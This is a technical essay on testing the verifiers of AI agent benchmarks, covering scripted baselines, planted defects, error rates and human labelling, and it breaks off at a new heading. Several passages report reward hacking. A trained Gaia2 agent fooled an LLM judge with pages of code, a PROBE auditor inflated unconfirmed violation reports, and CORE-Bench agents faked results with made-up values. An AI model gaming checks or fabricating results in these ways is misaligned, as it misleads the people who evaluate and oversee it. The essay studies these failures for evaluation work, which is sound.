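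*SciResearch-Eval* required its scripts' scores to fall in the right order before any model ran. In the benchmark, an agent measures a material's thermal properties by heating a sample and fitting a simulator to the results. The simulator may have coarse numerical settings or lack some of the physics. For each property, the agent gives a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value. Lower scores are better. A wider range raises the score, and a range that misses the true value adds a penalty of 40 times the gap between them. Widths and gaps are measured on a logarithmic scale.

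The builders compared a reference script that was given the ground truth with a careful script that followed sensible rules and a naive one that fitted everything.

| Measure | Reference | Careful script | Naive script |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Range score for the properties (lower is better)** | 0.009 | 0.018 | 1.54 |
| **Range score for a predicted measurement (lower is better)** | 1 | 6 | 206 |
| **Correctly judges whether the simulator is adequate** | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
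| **Correctly identifies the source of the error** | 100% | 100% | 55.3% |

The range scores separate all three scripts. The two measures of judgement do not distinguish the careful script from the reference, so they would be a poor way to compare two strong models.

The constant scripts mentioned earlier also failed where they should. One always rejected the simulator and was wrong on every control task, where the simulator was sound. Another always gave the numerical settings as the cause, which was right whenever they were the problem but wrong whenever the simulator lacked some physics.

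In the tasks that combined both problems, a script that only corrected the numerical settings scored 1.884, and none of its ranges contained the truth. A script that estimated the simulator's error did better, scoring 0.904, and 47% of its ranges contained the truth.

A score may rank the best script first and still fail to distinguish among bad ones. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) shows this with a test for agents that would help banks check their credit-scoring models. The test has six invented cases containing five faults in total. Ordinary automated checks already report three of the faults, and every agent sees that report.

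| Script | Cases judged correctly | Faults found | Faults found beyond the report | Other mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gives ideal answers** | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | None |
| **Repeats the report** | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | None |
| **Escalates every case** | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 12 unnecessary actions |
| **Flags harmless differences** | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 9 false alarms |
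| **Believes the developer** | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 3 false claims endorsed |

The four flawed scripts tie on the usual measures, cases judged correctly and faults found. They differ in the last two columns, which also show that none of them found anything new. Ahmadi Achachlouei then added another automated check, so that the report covered four of the five faults. The script that repeats the report had not changed, but it now judged five cases correctly and found four faults. An agent's score could rise in the same way when the software around it improves. Ahmadi Achachlouei wrote the scripts, cases and scoring rules, and has not yet tested a real agent, so the results concern only the measures.

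Comparing scripts with models can also show how much of a score requires a model. *MetroLLM-Bench* (Hendriks, 2026) tests language models as the software behind metro ticket machines. The benchmark's fixed script always calls the route planner, then the fare calculator, then submits its answer. It also reads some of the case data directly to check for closures and opening hours. On the 238 cases held out from training, the script scored 77.1 out of 100, Mistral Nemo 12B scored 56.67, and the best model scored 92.03.

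The script scored highest on finding routes (93.5) and calculating fares (91.7), and much lower on questions about times (52.1) and cases that combined several problems (68.9). A high route score is therefore weak evidence that a model can make decisions, since passing data from one tool to the next earns nearly full marks.

A model can score below the script even when the verifier is correct, because a model may fail to use a tool it has or submit its answer in the wrong format, and a script does neither. For two small Gemma models that Hendriks left out of the ranking, formatting errors caused about half the attempts to submit an answer to fail. Still, a builder who sees such a result should read some of the model's runs to find out whether it failed at the task or only at the format, and whether the task requires that format.

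### Planting defects in the verifier

A verifier that passes all these tests may be sound, or the tests may have missed its faults. Mutation testing, an established method in software engineering, helps to distinguish the two. The builder deliberately breaks a copy of the verifier, for example by deleting the line that compares refund amounts, and reruns the test solutions. If no verdict changes, the tests don't check that comparison, and the set needs a solution that refunds the wrong amount.

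Yin and colleagues tested the verifiers they had taken from existing benchmarks by altering one check at a time and requiring each change to alter the verdict on at least one test solution. This was one of six parts of an audit that also looked for verdicts that changed when the verifier ran again on the same input. Defects in the original verifiers led them to exclude 45 of 267 tasks, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench. In 35 of those, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

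A failure after planting a defect is informative only if the same test passes without the defect. Zhang, Kweon and Han's scripted agent passed all 200 runs in its normal setup but failed all 15 episodes behind corrupted software, so the corruption is the obvious explanation for the failures.

Checks that detect every planted defect can still miss others. Three successive versions of Ahmadi Achachlouei's evaluation passed all of their own checks (15, 41 and 62 respectively) but contained nine defects between them. In one version, the code meant to compare two programs never ran the one under test, so every comparison passed. Ahmadi Achachlouei later recreated the nine defects in 16 damaged versions of the evaluation. The current checks catch all 16, but three went undetected until the author added checks aimed at them.

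### Eight checks on τ-bench's verifier

In October 2026, Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, reported a fuller experiment of this kind on τ-bench. It used eight checks. Five look for unwanted side effects of scoring:

- Scoring a run must leave the database unchanged.
- Scoring the same run twice must give the same verdict and leave the same database.
- The order in which the harness scores runs must not affect the verdicts.
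- If scoring stops because of an error, the verifier must restore the database and report the error.
- After a session ends, the environment must still hold the state that the agent left.

The other three controls use scripts whose correct verdict is known. The do-nothing and say-only control extends the null agent that exposed a weakness in τ-bench's refusal tasks in 2025. The verifier must reject a script that does nothing and a script that outputs the required words without making the required changes. It must accept the reference solution and a script that uses an acceptable alternative spelling of some required text.

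Chen planted seven kinds of defect in the verifier, producing 21 damaged versions. Each version ran in τ-bench's retail and airline domains and in a small invented domain, for 63 combinations. A separate comparison confirmed that the damaged verifier behaved differently from the sound one in 57 of these. The eight checks detected 54 of the 57 and raised no false alarms on the sound verifier.

The three misses, one in each domain, all involved a verifier damaged so that it hides its own errors. The check on error handling depends on an error surfacing. None did, so it recorded the test as not applicable.

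Chen also removed the checks one at a time to see which were indispensable. A check is indispensable for a kind of defect if at least one detected case of that defect would be missed without it.

| Planted defect | Cases | Indispensable check |
|---|---|---|
| **Changes the database and never restores it** | 9 | Do-nothing and say-only control |
| **Restores the database only if scoring succeeds** | 9 | Error handling |
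| **Restores the database but not the list of actions** | 9 | None |
| **Lets the scoring order affect verdicts** | 9 | Scoring order |
| **Accepts every run** | 9 | Do-nothing and say-only control |
| **Ignores the database** | 7 | Do-nothing and say-only control |
| **Requires one exact spelling** | 5 | Alternative-spelling control |

The do-nothing and say-only control was needed to catch three kinds of defect. Its say-only script is particularly useful against a verifier that ignores the database, because such a verifier checks only what the agent says. The alternative-spelling control was needed to catch one kind, a verifier that accepts only one exact spelling. The reference solution uses that spelling, so it passes and doesn't reveal the defect.

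The reference-solution control caught two of the seven kinds of defect, but other checks also caught those cases. Reference solutions are still worth running because they can also reveal an impossible task or a broken environment, and Chen planted defects only in the scoring code. The result does show that a verifier's acceptance of the reference solution is little evidence that it will reject incorrect ones.

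Chen built all the defects, so 54 out of 57 is not an estimate of how many unknown faults the checks would find. Someone else might plant defects that make a different check indispensable. An attempt to use the method on a second benchmark failed because Chen's harness couldn't reconstruct the final state the reference solution should produce.

### A harness that scored the wrong database

The checks also exposed a real defect in τ-bench's scoring function. To judge a run, the function computes a short code, called a hash, from the agent's final database. It then resets the database, runs the reference solution and computes a second hash. If the two hashes match, the agent's database passes. The verdict is correct, but the function leaves the reference solution's database in place of the agent's.

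τ-bench's own runner was unaffected, because it uses this first verdict and doesn't read the database again. Chen's harness, however, scored each run separately after the session had ended. By then the first scoring had replaced the agent's database, so the second compared the reference solution's result with itself.

The harness had recorded 4,194 database passes in 4,320 runs. When Chen corrected the verdicts by replaying the agents' recorded tool calls on a clean database, only 2,883 runs passed. The success rate, which also depends on whether the agent's replies contain the required text, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The replay appears reliable, since all 33,402 tool responses matched the recorded ones exactly.

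| Agent | Recorded success rate | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash** | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| **Qwen3.7-Plus** | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| **Qwen3.8-Max** | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| **Qwen3.8-Flash** | 85.6% | 52.5% |

The correction moved DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from first place to third. Its original lead and the corrected gap between the top two agents are both too small to be meaningful. But DeepSeek is now 8.8 points behind Qwen3.7-Plus, more than chance would readily explain on these 30 tasks. Subtracting the average error of 28.8 points from every agent's score would not have shown this change, because individual agents lost between 24.0 and 33.6 points.

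The fault in Chen's harness became visible when an agent that only said goodbye passed the database check. Scoring the same finished run twice and checking the database in between would also have revealed it, without any model. Running the reference solution through the harness would not have exposed the fault, because that solution's database is supposed to match the reference. A null agent would not have exposed it in τ-bench's own runner, where the verdicts were correct.

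On WorkArena, the verdict depends on when the harness calls the verifier. A script in the web page sets a warning if the agent changes a field that the task didn't mention. The warning is stored in the page, so it is lost when the agent submits the form and a new page loads. When Abrich called the verifier once, after submission, it accepted all 36 valid runs in which an extra field had been filled in. When the harness called it after every field, it caught every extra field that was filled in first, and every extra drop-down menu that was filled in last. It still accepted all eight runs in which the extra field came last and was a text field or a link to another record.

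An agent that fills in a field and submits the form in one step gets only the later check, while an agent limited to one action per step also gets the earlier ones. Two agents can therefore submit the same wrong form and get different verdicts.

Scripts must go through the same scoring path as models, with the same harness, the same division into steps and the same verifier calls in the same order. A separate test that calls the verifier directly can pass even when the benchmark's published scores are wrong. If the builder stores model runs and scores them later, they should put script runs in the same store and score them with the same job.

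## Why results from scripts do not carry over to models

Suppose the repaired refund desk has passed every check so far. Its verifier accepts the reference solution, rejects the null agent and classifies every altered solution correctly. The builder then runs a strong model, and the verifier wrongly accepts a quarter of the model's failed runs. This can happen with the same verifier because the model fails in ways that none of the scripts covered.

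### How the error rates depend on the policy

The false acceptance rate is an average over a policy's failures. To see what goes into it, sort the failures into kinds. Let *w*ₖ be the share of the policy's failures that belong to kind *k*, and *a*ₖ the share of those that the verifier accepts. The false acceptance rate (FAR) is then

FAR = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ.

The policy determines the shares *w*, while the acceptance rates *a* depend mainly on the verifier. A null agent's score gives only the acceptance rate for empty runs.

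Suppose runs at the refund desk fail in three ways. An empty run does nothing. In a partly done run, the agent stops too early, for instance after promising a refund it never pays. In a plausible but wrong run, the agent finishes the task but makes a mistake, such as filling in the refusal form correctly and then telling the customer the money is on its way. Suppose also that the verifier accepts none of the empty runs, 10% of the partly done ones and 40% of the plausible but wrong ones (invented numbers).

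| Policy | Empty | Partly done | Plausible but wrong | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Null agent** | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Weak model** | 70% | 25% | 5% | 4.5% |
| **Strong model** | 10% | 40% | 50% | 24% |

For the strong model, the sum is 0.10 × 0 + 0.40 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.24. The null agent's rate of 0% is correct, but it provides no information about the other two.

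A strong model fails less often than a weak one, but that may not make up for the higher rate at which the verifier wrongly accepts its failures. For example, if the weak model fails 80 of 100 tasks and the verifier accepts about 5% of those failures, it wrongly accepts about 4 runs. If the strong model fails only 40 tasks but the verifier accepts about 25% of those failures, it wrongly accepts about 10.

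A builder can use altered solutions to estimate the acceptance rates before running a model, but not the shares. The estimates carry over to the model only if the alterations resemble its mistakes. A builder who represents "plausible but wrong" with a wrong date in the refusal form will measure an acceptance rate of zero. If the model's mistakes are mostly false statements to the customer, which the verifier never reads, the real rate could be close to 100%.

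The false rejection rate (FRR) also depends on the form of the correct answers. Suppose a verifier always accepts half of a model's correct answers but accepts the other half only 60% of the time, perhaps because the model writes dates in an unusual style. The verifier then rejects 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the model's correct answers. The same person often writes both the reference solution and the verifier, so the solution usually takes the expected form and its FRR is zero.

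Diagnostic tests have the same problem, which doctors call the spectrum effect. A blood test may detect nearly every advanced tumour but miss many early ones, so it will detect a larger share of cancers in a hospital where most patients are very ill than in a screening clinic. Testing a verifier only on null agents and crude scripts is like evaluating the blood test only on advanced tumours.

When a language model is the judge, its error rate can depend heavily on which model wrote the answers. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), 15 models judged answers that 15 models had written. Weaker writers' wrong answers were easier to reject because they contained more surface errors, such as self-contradictions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), which reviews 58 studies of verifier errors, including this one, reports that one judge rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak writer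 but only 17% from a strong one.

The writer's ability had much less effect on whether the judge accepted correct answers, but the difficulty of the problem had a large effect. The judge rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A model that solves harder problems can therefore lose more credit to false rejections.

These judges had no answer key, so a strong writer could fool them more easily than it could fool a program that compares databases. Gupta and Joshi offer only a hypothesis that the same shift occurs in verifiers that have a key. There is some evidence from agents, though. *Navital Gym* (Bathla, 2026) cites a calculation from the banking benchmark TauIndianBankBench of what would happen if the verifier checked only the final records. Depending on the model, it would pass 6.5% to 12.0% of all sessions even though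 the assistant had skipped a required step or made a change nobody requested. Some of this variation may reflect how often each model fails.

### A score that looks right

A benchmark's score combines both kinds of error. If a model truly succeeds on a share *s* of the tasks, its expected score *S* is

*S* = *s*(1 − FRR) + (1 − *s*)FAR.

Suppose a strong model truly succeeds on 60% of the tasks, and the verifier has a false rejection rate of 20% and a false acceptance rate of 24%. The model's score is 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.24 = 0.576. The first term counts the successes the verifier accepts, and the second counts the failures it accepts.

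The measured success rate of 57.6% is only 2.4 points below the true rate because the verifier's errors nearly cancel out, which makes the benchmark seem more accurate than it is. Out of every 100 runs, the verifier rejects 12 good ones and accepts 9.6 bad ones, so one in six accepted runs is bad. A developer who reads the rejected runs to find the model's weaknesses will also waste time, because 12 of the 42.4 rejected runs have nothing wrong with them.

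Rearranging the formula shows what happens when builders compare models:

*S* = FAR + (1 − FRR − FAR)*s*.

If the verifier had the same two error rates for every model, it would shrink the differences between models but keep the models in the right order, provided that the two rates add up to less than 100%. With rates of 20% and 24%, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 5.6 points, because the gap is multiplied by 1 minus the sum of the rates. This multiplier is the combined score that Yin and colleagues used for verifiers, on a scale of 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100.

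When the error rates differ between models, the order can change too.

| Model | True success rate | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 60% | 20% | 24% | 57.6% |
| **B** | 57% | 0% | 4.5% | 58.9% |

Model B scores higher than model A, although model A does more of the tasks correctly. No script would reveal this reversal, because it comes from how each model succeeds and fails.

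### The ARE Verifier

Meta's developers tested the verifier of the Gaia2 benchmark on altered solutions, on real model runs and by training a model against it. Gaia2 has 1,120 scenarios on a simulated smartphone with apps such as email, messages and shopping. In one scenario, the agent asks colleagues who will order a taxi and must order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. The clock keeps running while the agent computes its next step. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark, and *ARE* (Meta Superintelligence Labs, 2025) describes the underlying platform, Agents Research Environments.

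The ARE Verifier ignores actions that only read information. It compares actions that change something, such as sending an email, with a list of correct actions that a person wrote for each scenario. The agent must use each tool that makes changes exactly as often as the list requires. The verifier then tries to match every action on the list with one the agent took. Some details must be identical, such as which email the agent replied to, while a language model judges whether a message's text is equivalent. The verifier also checks the timing, and the order when one action depends on another.

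This design assumes that only one set of changes is correct. If the list has the agent send a message with the Chats app, an agent that sends the same message with the Messages app fails. The scenario's writer therefore has to make the user's instructions precise enough to rule out the alternative.

Meta's developers first altered the correct actions in ways they knew to be harmless or damaging and checked the verifier's verdicts, much as Abrich and Yin and colleagues did. Such tests are quick to repeat after every change to it. But according to *ARE*, they "only catch anticipated behaviors", and the altered runs may not resemble what a real agent would do.

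The developers therefore also collected 450 runs by agents built on various models and labelled each one by hand. They compared the ARE Verifier with a simpler judge, a language model that received all the agent's actions and the criteria in one prompt. Both used Llama 3.3 70B.

| Verifier | Agreement with human labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Language model alone** | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
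| **ARE Verifier** | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Recall is one minus the false rejection rate, so the false rejection rate was 5% for the ARE Verifier and 17% for the simpler judge. Precision is the share of accepted runs that truly succeeded. The false acceptance rate can't be calculated from precision alone, because it also depends on how many runs failed.

Together, however, the published figures are consistent with about 139 successful runs and 311 failed ones. If those counts are right, the simpler judge accepted about 102 of the failed runs, a false acceptance rate of 33%, and the ARE Verifier accepted about one. The counts are approximate because the published figures have only two decimal places.

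The results are specific to a particular setup. When the developers replaced Llama with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 but kept the prompts they had tuned for Llama, precision fell only from 0.99 to 0.98, but recall fell from 0.95 to 0.89, which means the false rejection rate more than doubled, from 5% to 11%.

Training a model with the verifier as its reward revealed another kind of fault. In search scenarios, the only change that counts is the message that gives the user an answer, and the agent learned to fill this message with increasingly complex code. In one example, asked to find the contact with whom the user had the most calendar events, it replied with a helpful opening sentence and a long stretch of template code but named no one. The code overwhelmed the language model that judged the message, and the verifier accepted the reply.

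The developers fixed this by adding a task-independent check on message style. Their altered solutions could have found the fault only if someone had already thought of sending the judge a page of code, because changing a name or deleting a sentence in a correct answer doesn't produce one.

The agent exploited an initial version of the verifier, and *ARE* doesn't say whether the 450 runs came before or after the repair. The episode is therefore not evidence that a verifier with a precision of 0.99 later failed under training. *ARE* also describes only one exploit and doesn't report how often the agent used it.

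### Navital Gym

Bathla's benchmark, Navital Gym, has more detailed results from scripts. Its 321 tasks cover everyday work in India, such as planning train journeys, settling disputes on the instant payment system UPI, calculating the goods and services tax (GST), filling in forms, and answering customers in Hindi and other languages. Fixed rules, not a language model, grade every task. An agent that declines a customer's request must also give the right reason in a structured field.

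Each of the six environments has a reference agent that should score 1.00. A reviewer also solved by hand all 40 tasks that involve several identity documents and agreed with the answer key. Bathla then ran simple scripts that read nothing, with a limit of 25% on their scores.

| Script | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| **Empty answer** | 50 UPI tasks | 0 |
| **Always refuses** | 50 UPI tasks | 0 |
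| **Most common answer** | 50 UPI tasks | 2 |
| **Most common answer** | 76 support tasks | 13% |
| **Right actions, but replies in English** | 76 support tasks | 0% |
| **Reads everything, makes two slips** | 50 GST tasks | 80% |

All of these scripts except the careless GST script stayed below the limit. That script is much more capable than the others because it reads the documents and does most of the work correctly. Its two slips may not affect the answer in 40 of the 50 tasks, so its 80% score doesn't necessarily mean that the grading rules are wrong.

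The result limits what a GST score can show. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 42 of the 50 tasks (84%), only two more than the careless script. A reader who knew only the scores of the scripts that read nothing would think 84% was far above the baseline.

After the first releases, Bathla found errors in the grading rules and the tasks, and fixed them in version 1.1. The number of solved tasks changed after these fixes.

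| Model | Solved before the fixes | Solved after | Recorded failures before | Recorded failures after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 264 of 321 | 315 of 321 | 57 | 6 |
| **Claude Sonnet 5.5** | 256 of 321 | 302 of 321 | 65 | 19 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 177 of 321 | 205 of 321 | 144 | 116 |

The new version reduced Opus's recorded failures by 89% and Haiku's by 19%. This is to be expected when a benchmark has faults and a strong model makes few mistakes of its own, because faulty tasks then account for most of its failures. The gap between the two models also grew from 87 tasks to 110, so the faults had hidden part of the difference between them.

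The 51 extra tasks for Opus are not a count of false rejections, since Bathla changed prompts and tasks as well as grading rules. Some of the new rules are also stricter, such as an exact check on refund amounts. Each model had only one run per task, so chance may have contributed too.

Bathla doesn't report whether the reference agents scored 1.00 before the fixes, so it's unclear how many of the faults the scripts had missed. But a reference solution can easily miss some of them. Version 1.1 added the origin and return city to the travel prompts, and a script that already contains those cities doesn't need them in the prompt. It also added a fee for staying in certain parts of Ladakh, and a reference written from the same incomplete rules would have left out the fee too.

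Bathla lists several faults that remained after the fixes. In the UPI tasks, for example, the instructions did not specify how to arrange the fields of an answer. The grading program checks for them at the top level, but some models put them inside a labelled group. When Bathla accepted one level of grouping, Haiku's score rose from 26 to 32 of the 50 tasks, and no other model's score changed.

If those 32 runs were all correct, the verifier falsely rejected 6 of them, or about 19%. For the other models, the same fault caused no false rejections. A reference solution would not have exposed the fault either, assuming its author used the layout the grader reads.

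The same layout caused even more trouble on a separate set of UPI tasks, in which a payment fails but the money still leaves the customer's account. Haiku scored 0 of 75, and 74 of its answers had the details in a labelled group. A much smaller model trained on worked examples from the benchmark scored 73, presumably in part because it had learned the layout from them. Many of Haiku's answers also contained other errors. Bathla did not regrade the answers, so Haiku's zero does not show how many of the tasks it can do.

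Formatting also mattered in the travel tasks, where an agent gets one chance to repair an answer with an invalid format. Opus solved 51 of the 55 tasks with this chance, but only 37 if Bathla counted just the answers that were valid at first. Sonnet dropped from 46 to 30 and Haiku from 19 to 18. A reference script always submits a valid answer, so its results can't show that allowing a repair adds 16 tasks to Sonnet's score and only one to Haiku's.

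### Training as a search for errors

Training exposed the ARE Verifier's fault because it rewards a model for finding such faults. The model attempts each task many times, the verifier accepts or rejects each attempt, and training makes the accepted behaviour more common. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) divides the accepted answers into correct ones and accepted errors. Training doesn't change which answers belong to each group, but it changes how often the model produces them, and both groups earn the same reward.

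Training can raise a verifier's false acceptance rate to 100% without any change to the verifier's code. Out of 100 attempts by the strong model at the refund desk, the verifier accepts 57.6 on average, of which 48 are correct and 9.6 are wrong. Suppose the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same attempt, and the model learns to produce only attempts like the accepted ones, in the same proportions. Its score rises to 100%, and its true success rate rises from 60% to 83%. The false acceptance rate rises from 24% to 100%, because the verifier accepts all of the model's remaining failures.

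Training can change both the mix of failures and how often the verifier accepts each kind. If a consistent verifier accepts 40% of plausible but wrong runs, it always accepts some variants and always rejects the others. A model under training gradually shifts to the variants that pass.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that this makes the type of error more important than its frequency. A model can't learn to exploit random errors, so they mostly slow its progress. In one experiment they review, the researchers reversed the reward on 40% of the questions, and the trained model still solved 72.02% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.85% without the errors. In another, the verifier wrongly rewarded answers containing the trigger "python", and the model ended with 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a sound verifier. When a trigger worked only half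 the time, the model did not learn to use it.

Some of the errors that models exploit are very simple. In one study, training against a model judge on mathematics problems collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly because the model learned to submit nothing. Empty outputs made up 88% of the judge's false acceptances. A null agent also submits nothing, so a builder who had run one would probably have found the fault before training began. Scripts are therefore worth running, even though they can't establish a model's error rates.

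*PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model learned to exploit a judge during training. The model was trained as an auditor, which plays a customer of a flight-booking agent and tries to make the agent break any of 20 rules. Ordinary code detects violations of 16 rules, and a language model helps to judge the other four, including one that requires the agent to get explicit confirmation before it changes a booking. The auditor earns a reward for each violation that these checks report, so a false report here has the same effect as a false acceptance elsewhere.

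With one training method, the number of reported violations of the confirmation rule rose from 133 to 302 during training. Mishra and colleagues checked these reports with a fixed program, which confirmed none of them. Two people also labelled 208 of the judge's verdicts on the four rules. They agreed with each other almost perfectly, but the judge agreed with them on only 39.6%.

A second training method produced no such increase with the same judge, so a verifier's errors don't lead every trained model to the same exploit. The main result, the share of the 20 rules for which the auditor found at least one violation, fell only from 60% to 55% for the best auditors after the correction, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same. Two of the paper's authors labelled the verdicts, and the fixed program may have missed violations that depend on meaning, but neither limitation explains why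 the reports more than doubled with none confirmed.

A model may also fail to exploit an error in the verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which programming tests accepted some wrong programs. These tests raised the reward during training by 8.37 points but had almost no effect on accuracy in new tasks, and the share of rewarded errors did not grow over 800 training steps. Most of the training studies in their review use mathematics problems and models from the Qwen family, and they found none on verifiers for agents. How often a model would learn to exploit a verifier like the refund desk's is an open question. Exploitable errors are common in agent benchmarks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated audits obtained near-perfect scores on 9 of 10 popular benchmarks without solving a single task.

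More data from the same verifier doesn't help reveal whether it accepts wrong answers. Moya and colleagues prove this for a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Suppose every accepted answer is correct in one case, and some are wrong in another. If the verifier gives the same verdicts in both cases, training produces the same kind of record, with the same answers, rewards and model updates. No program that uses only that record can distinguish the two cases. Someone has to check the accepted answers another way, for instance by reading a sample.

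### Could enough scripts replace the models?

A builder might reply that there were too few scripts. If the scripts covered every way a run could end, they would test all of the verifier's behaviour, and running a model would be unnecessary.

Results from scripts do carry over to models if the builder can list every outcome that an agent could reach and the verifier judges all of them correctly. Both of the verifier's error rates are then zero for every policy, including models that don't exist yet. The mix of failures a model produces doesn't matter, because the verifier rejects all of them.

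Few agent tasks are small enough for a script to try everything an agent could do. If an agent at the refund desk can refund any of 1,000 orders by any whole number of cents up to the tool's $200 limit, it has 20 million possible single refunds and about 200 trillion possible pairs. They don't all need to be tried if the verifier compares the whole database with the expected one, because it then rejects any difference. But the right verdict may also depend on what the agent tells the customer, and nobody can list every possible message.

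Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a setting where such a list is possible. Rules allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, which can be combined in 124,416 ways. For each combination, a program works out the right decision and exactly which features it depends on. The model has to explain the decision by naming those features, and it loses credit for omitting any or adding irrelevant ones.

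With this information, the researchers could measure a verifier's faults without running a model. For example, removing one important rule made the verifier wrong in 10.1% of all combinations. Another faulty verifier checked only whether the features an explanation named were enough to determine the decision, so it didn't penalize naming irrelevant features as well. Given pairs of prepared explanations of different quality, it scored the worse one higher 20.8% of the time, with ties counted as half.

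During training against this second verifier, a model's reward reached 0.940 while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, a risk that the tests on prepared explanations had revealed. In one case, it named eight features when only three mattered.

The researchers still needed a model for part of the prediction. To predict what kind of harm a faulty verifier would cause, they combined the tests with a short pilot run that measured how often the model's attempts all received the maximum reward, which leaves training with nothing to learn from. The amount of harm also varied between models and training setups, and they could not explain why. Someone who knows every error in a verifier still can't tell from that how often a particular model will run into them.

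Scripts can give an upper limit on the false acceptance rate even when a builder can't list every outcome. If the list of failure kinds is complete and the acceptance rate within each kind stays the same, no policy's false acceptance rate can exceed the highest rate on the list, which is 40% at the refund desk. That limit is too high to be of much use, and a model trained against the verifier can exceed it by learning which variants within a kind pass.

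Knowing what to put on the list is harder. Mishra and colleagues compared their trained auditors with a fixed set of scripted conversations. The scripts exposed violations of only one of the 20 rules, while the best of the trained auditors exposed violations of 11. The scripts also reached 11 only when an expert had specified what triggers a violation of each rule, and even then they exposed fewer violations in total.

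This experiment looked for faults in an agent, but someone who writes test solutions for a verifier faces the same difficulty. A script can reproduce a failure only after its author has thought of it or seen it. The builder of the refund desk would probably not think of a refusal that has the right date in the form but promises money in the message until a model had produced one. Turning that run into a script and adding it to the set then takes a few minutes.

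## Measuring the verifier on a real model's runs

To measure how often the refund desk's verifier wrongly accepts or rejects a model's runs, the builder needs people to check a sample of them. The builder first chooses the models, runs them through the final harness and samples both accepted and rejected runs. People then label the sampled runs without seeing the verdicts. The builder uses their labels to estimate both error rates and find what to repair, then scores the runs again with the repaired verifier.

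### Choosing the models

The builder should test the verifier on runs from both a weak model and a strong one, because its error rates can differ between them. A weak model costs little to run and exposes crude faults, such as credit for an empty answer. A strong model's mistakes are more plausible, and it finds more correct solutions that the builder didn't think of.

At least one model should come from a different developer, since models with similar training may share habits. Even within one family, a single model isn't enough. Testing only Claude Opus on Bathla's payment tasks would have missed the answer-layout fault, which changed only Claude Haiku's score. If the budget covers labels for only one model, the strongest is usually the best choice, because its failures are the hardest to judge.

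The models must go through the same scoring path as the published benchmark, as the scripts did. The builder should store every message, tool call and final state so that a repaired verifier can score the same runs later.

### Reading some runs before labelling

Reading a few dozen runs before labelling hundreds can prevent wasted work, because some faults spoil every run. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. They then used a language model to search the logs from four of the benchmarks for signs of problems.

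On τ-bench's airline tasks, the researchers had used a scaffold from the benchmark's official repository that shows the model worked examples. When they searched the logs, they found that these examples included tasks from the test itself. By then the runs had cost about $1,000, and they had to discard them all. A reference solution or null agent would not have exposed this leak, because neither uses the examples.

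On the other three benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing software package in 40% to 56% of failed tasks. The obstacles didn't necessarily cause the failures. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, agents also ran into such obstacles in 28% of the tasks where they completed at least one part.

In other logs, agents had not done the work the task was meant to test. In CORE-Bench, an agent has to reproduce the results of a scientific paper by running its code. One agent searched the code for an axis label instead of running it, and another put made-up values in the file after the script failed. On a benchmark of web questions, an agent that couldn't find an answer tried to abstain and explained why, but the grader treated the explanation as an answer.

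Kapoor and colleagues manually checked 116 runs that a language model had flagged and confirmed 87% to 100% of the flags, depending on the benchmark. They did not manually check unflagged runs, so nobody knows how many problems the model missed.

Runs with surprising scores are good ones to read first. Zhu and colleagues advise builders to look for easy tasks that agents always fail, which may be impossible, and for agents that succeed only on hard tasks, which may have shortcuts. They followed this advice on CVE-Bench, where agents attack websites. In one kind of attack, the agent must make a website send a request to a forbidden server. Agents passed suspiciously often because they could contact the server themselves. Blocking that route lowered their success rate by 10%.

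### Sampling and labelling

The builder needs labels for both accepted and rejected runs, since each group contains a different kind of error. The runs to label should be chosen at random within each group, because picking the ones that look odd helps find faults but doesn't give a reliable estimate of how common they are. Equal numbers from both groups are a reasonable start. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes adjusting the split between successes and failures as labels come in, to get a narrower confidence interval from the same number of labels.

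The people who label the runs should see the instructions, the deployment policy, the full conversation, the tool calls and the final state. They should not see the verifier's verdict, because it can influence them. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports this weakness in its own study, where the labelling form showed the judge's verdict. Hiding the model's name prevents a similar bias. It's also best to hide the expected database, because labellers who see it may copy its mistakes.

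Two people should label each run independently, using a written definition of success, and then settle their disagreements. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, two people labelled 120 runs on τ²-bench and agreed on 84% of them when asked whether the agent had handled the customer's request correctly. They agreed less often on whether it had complied with the deployment policy, even after a meeting to clarify that question. If two people still disagree about a run, the task or the rules may be ambiguous, and the builder should fix any ambiguity before concluding that the verifier is wrong.

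### The estimate for the refund desk

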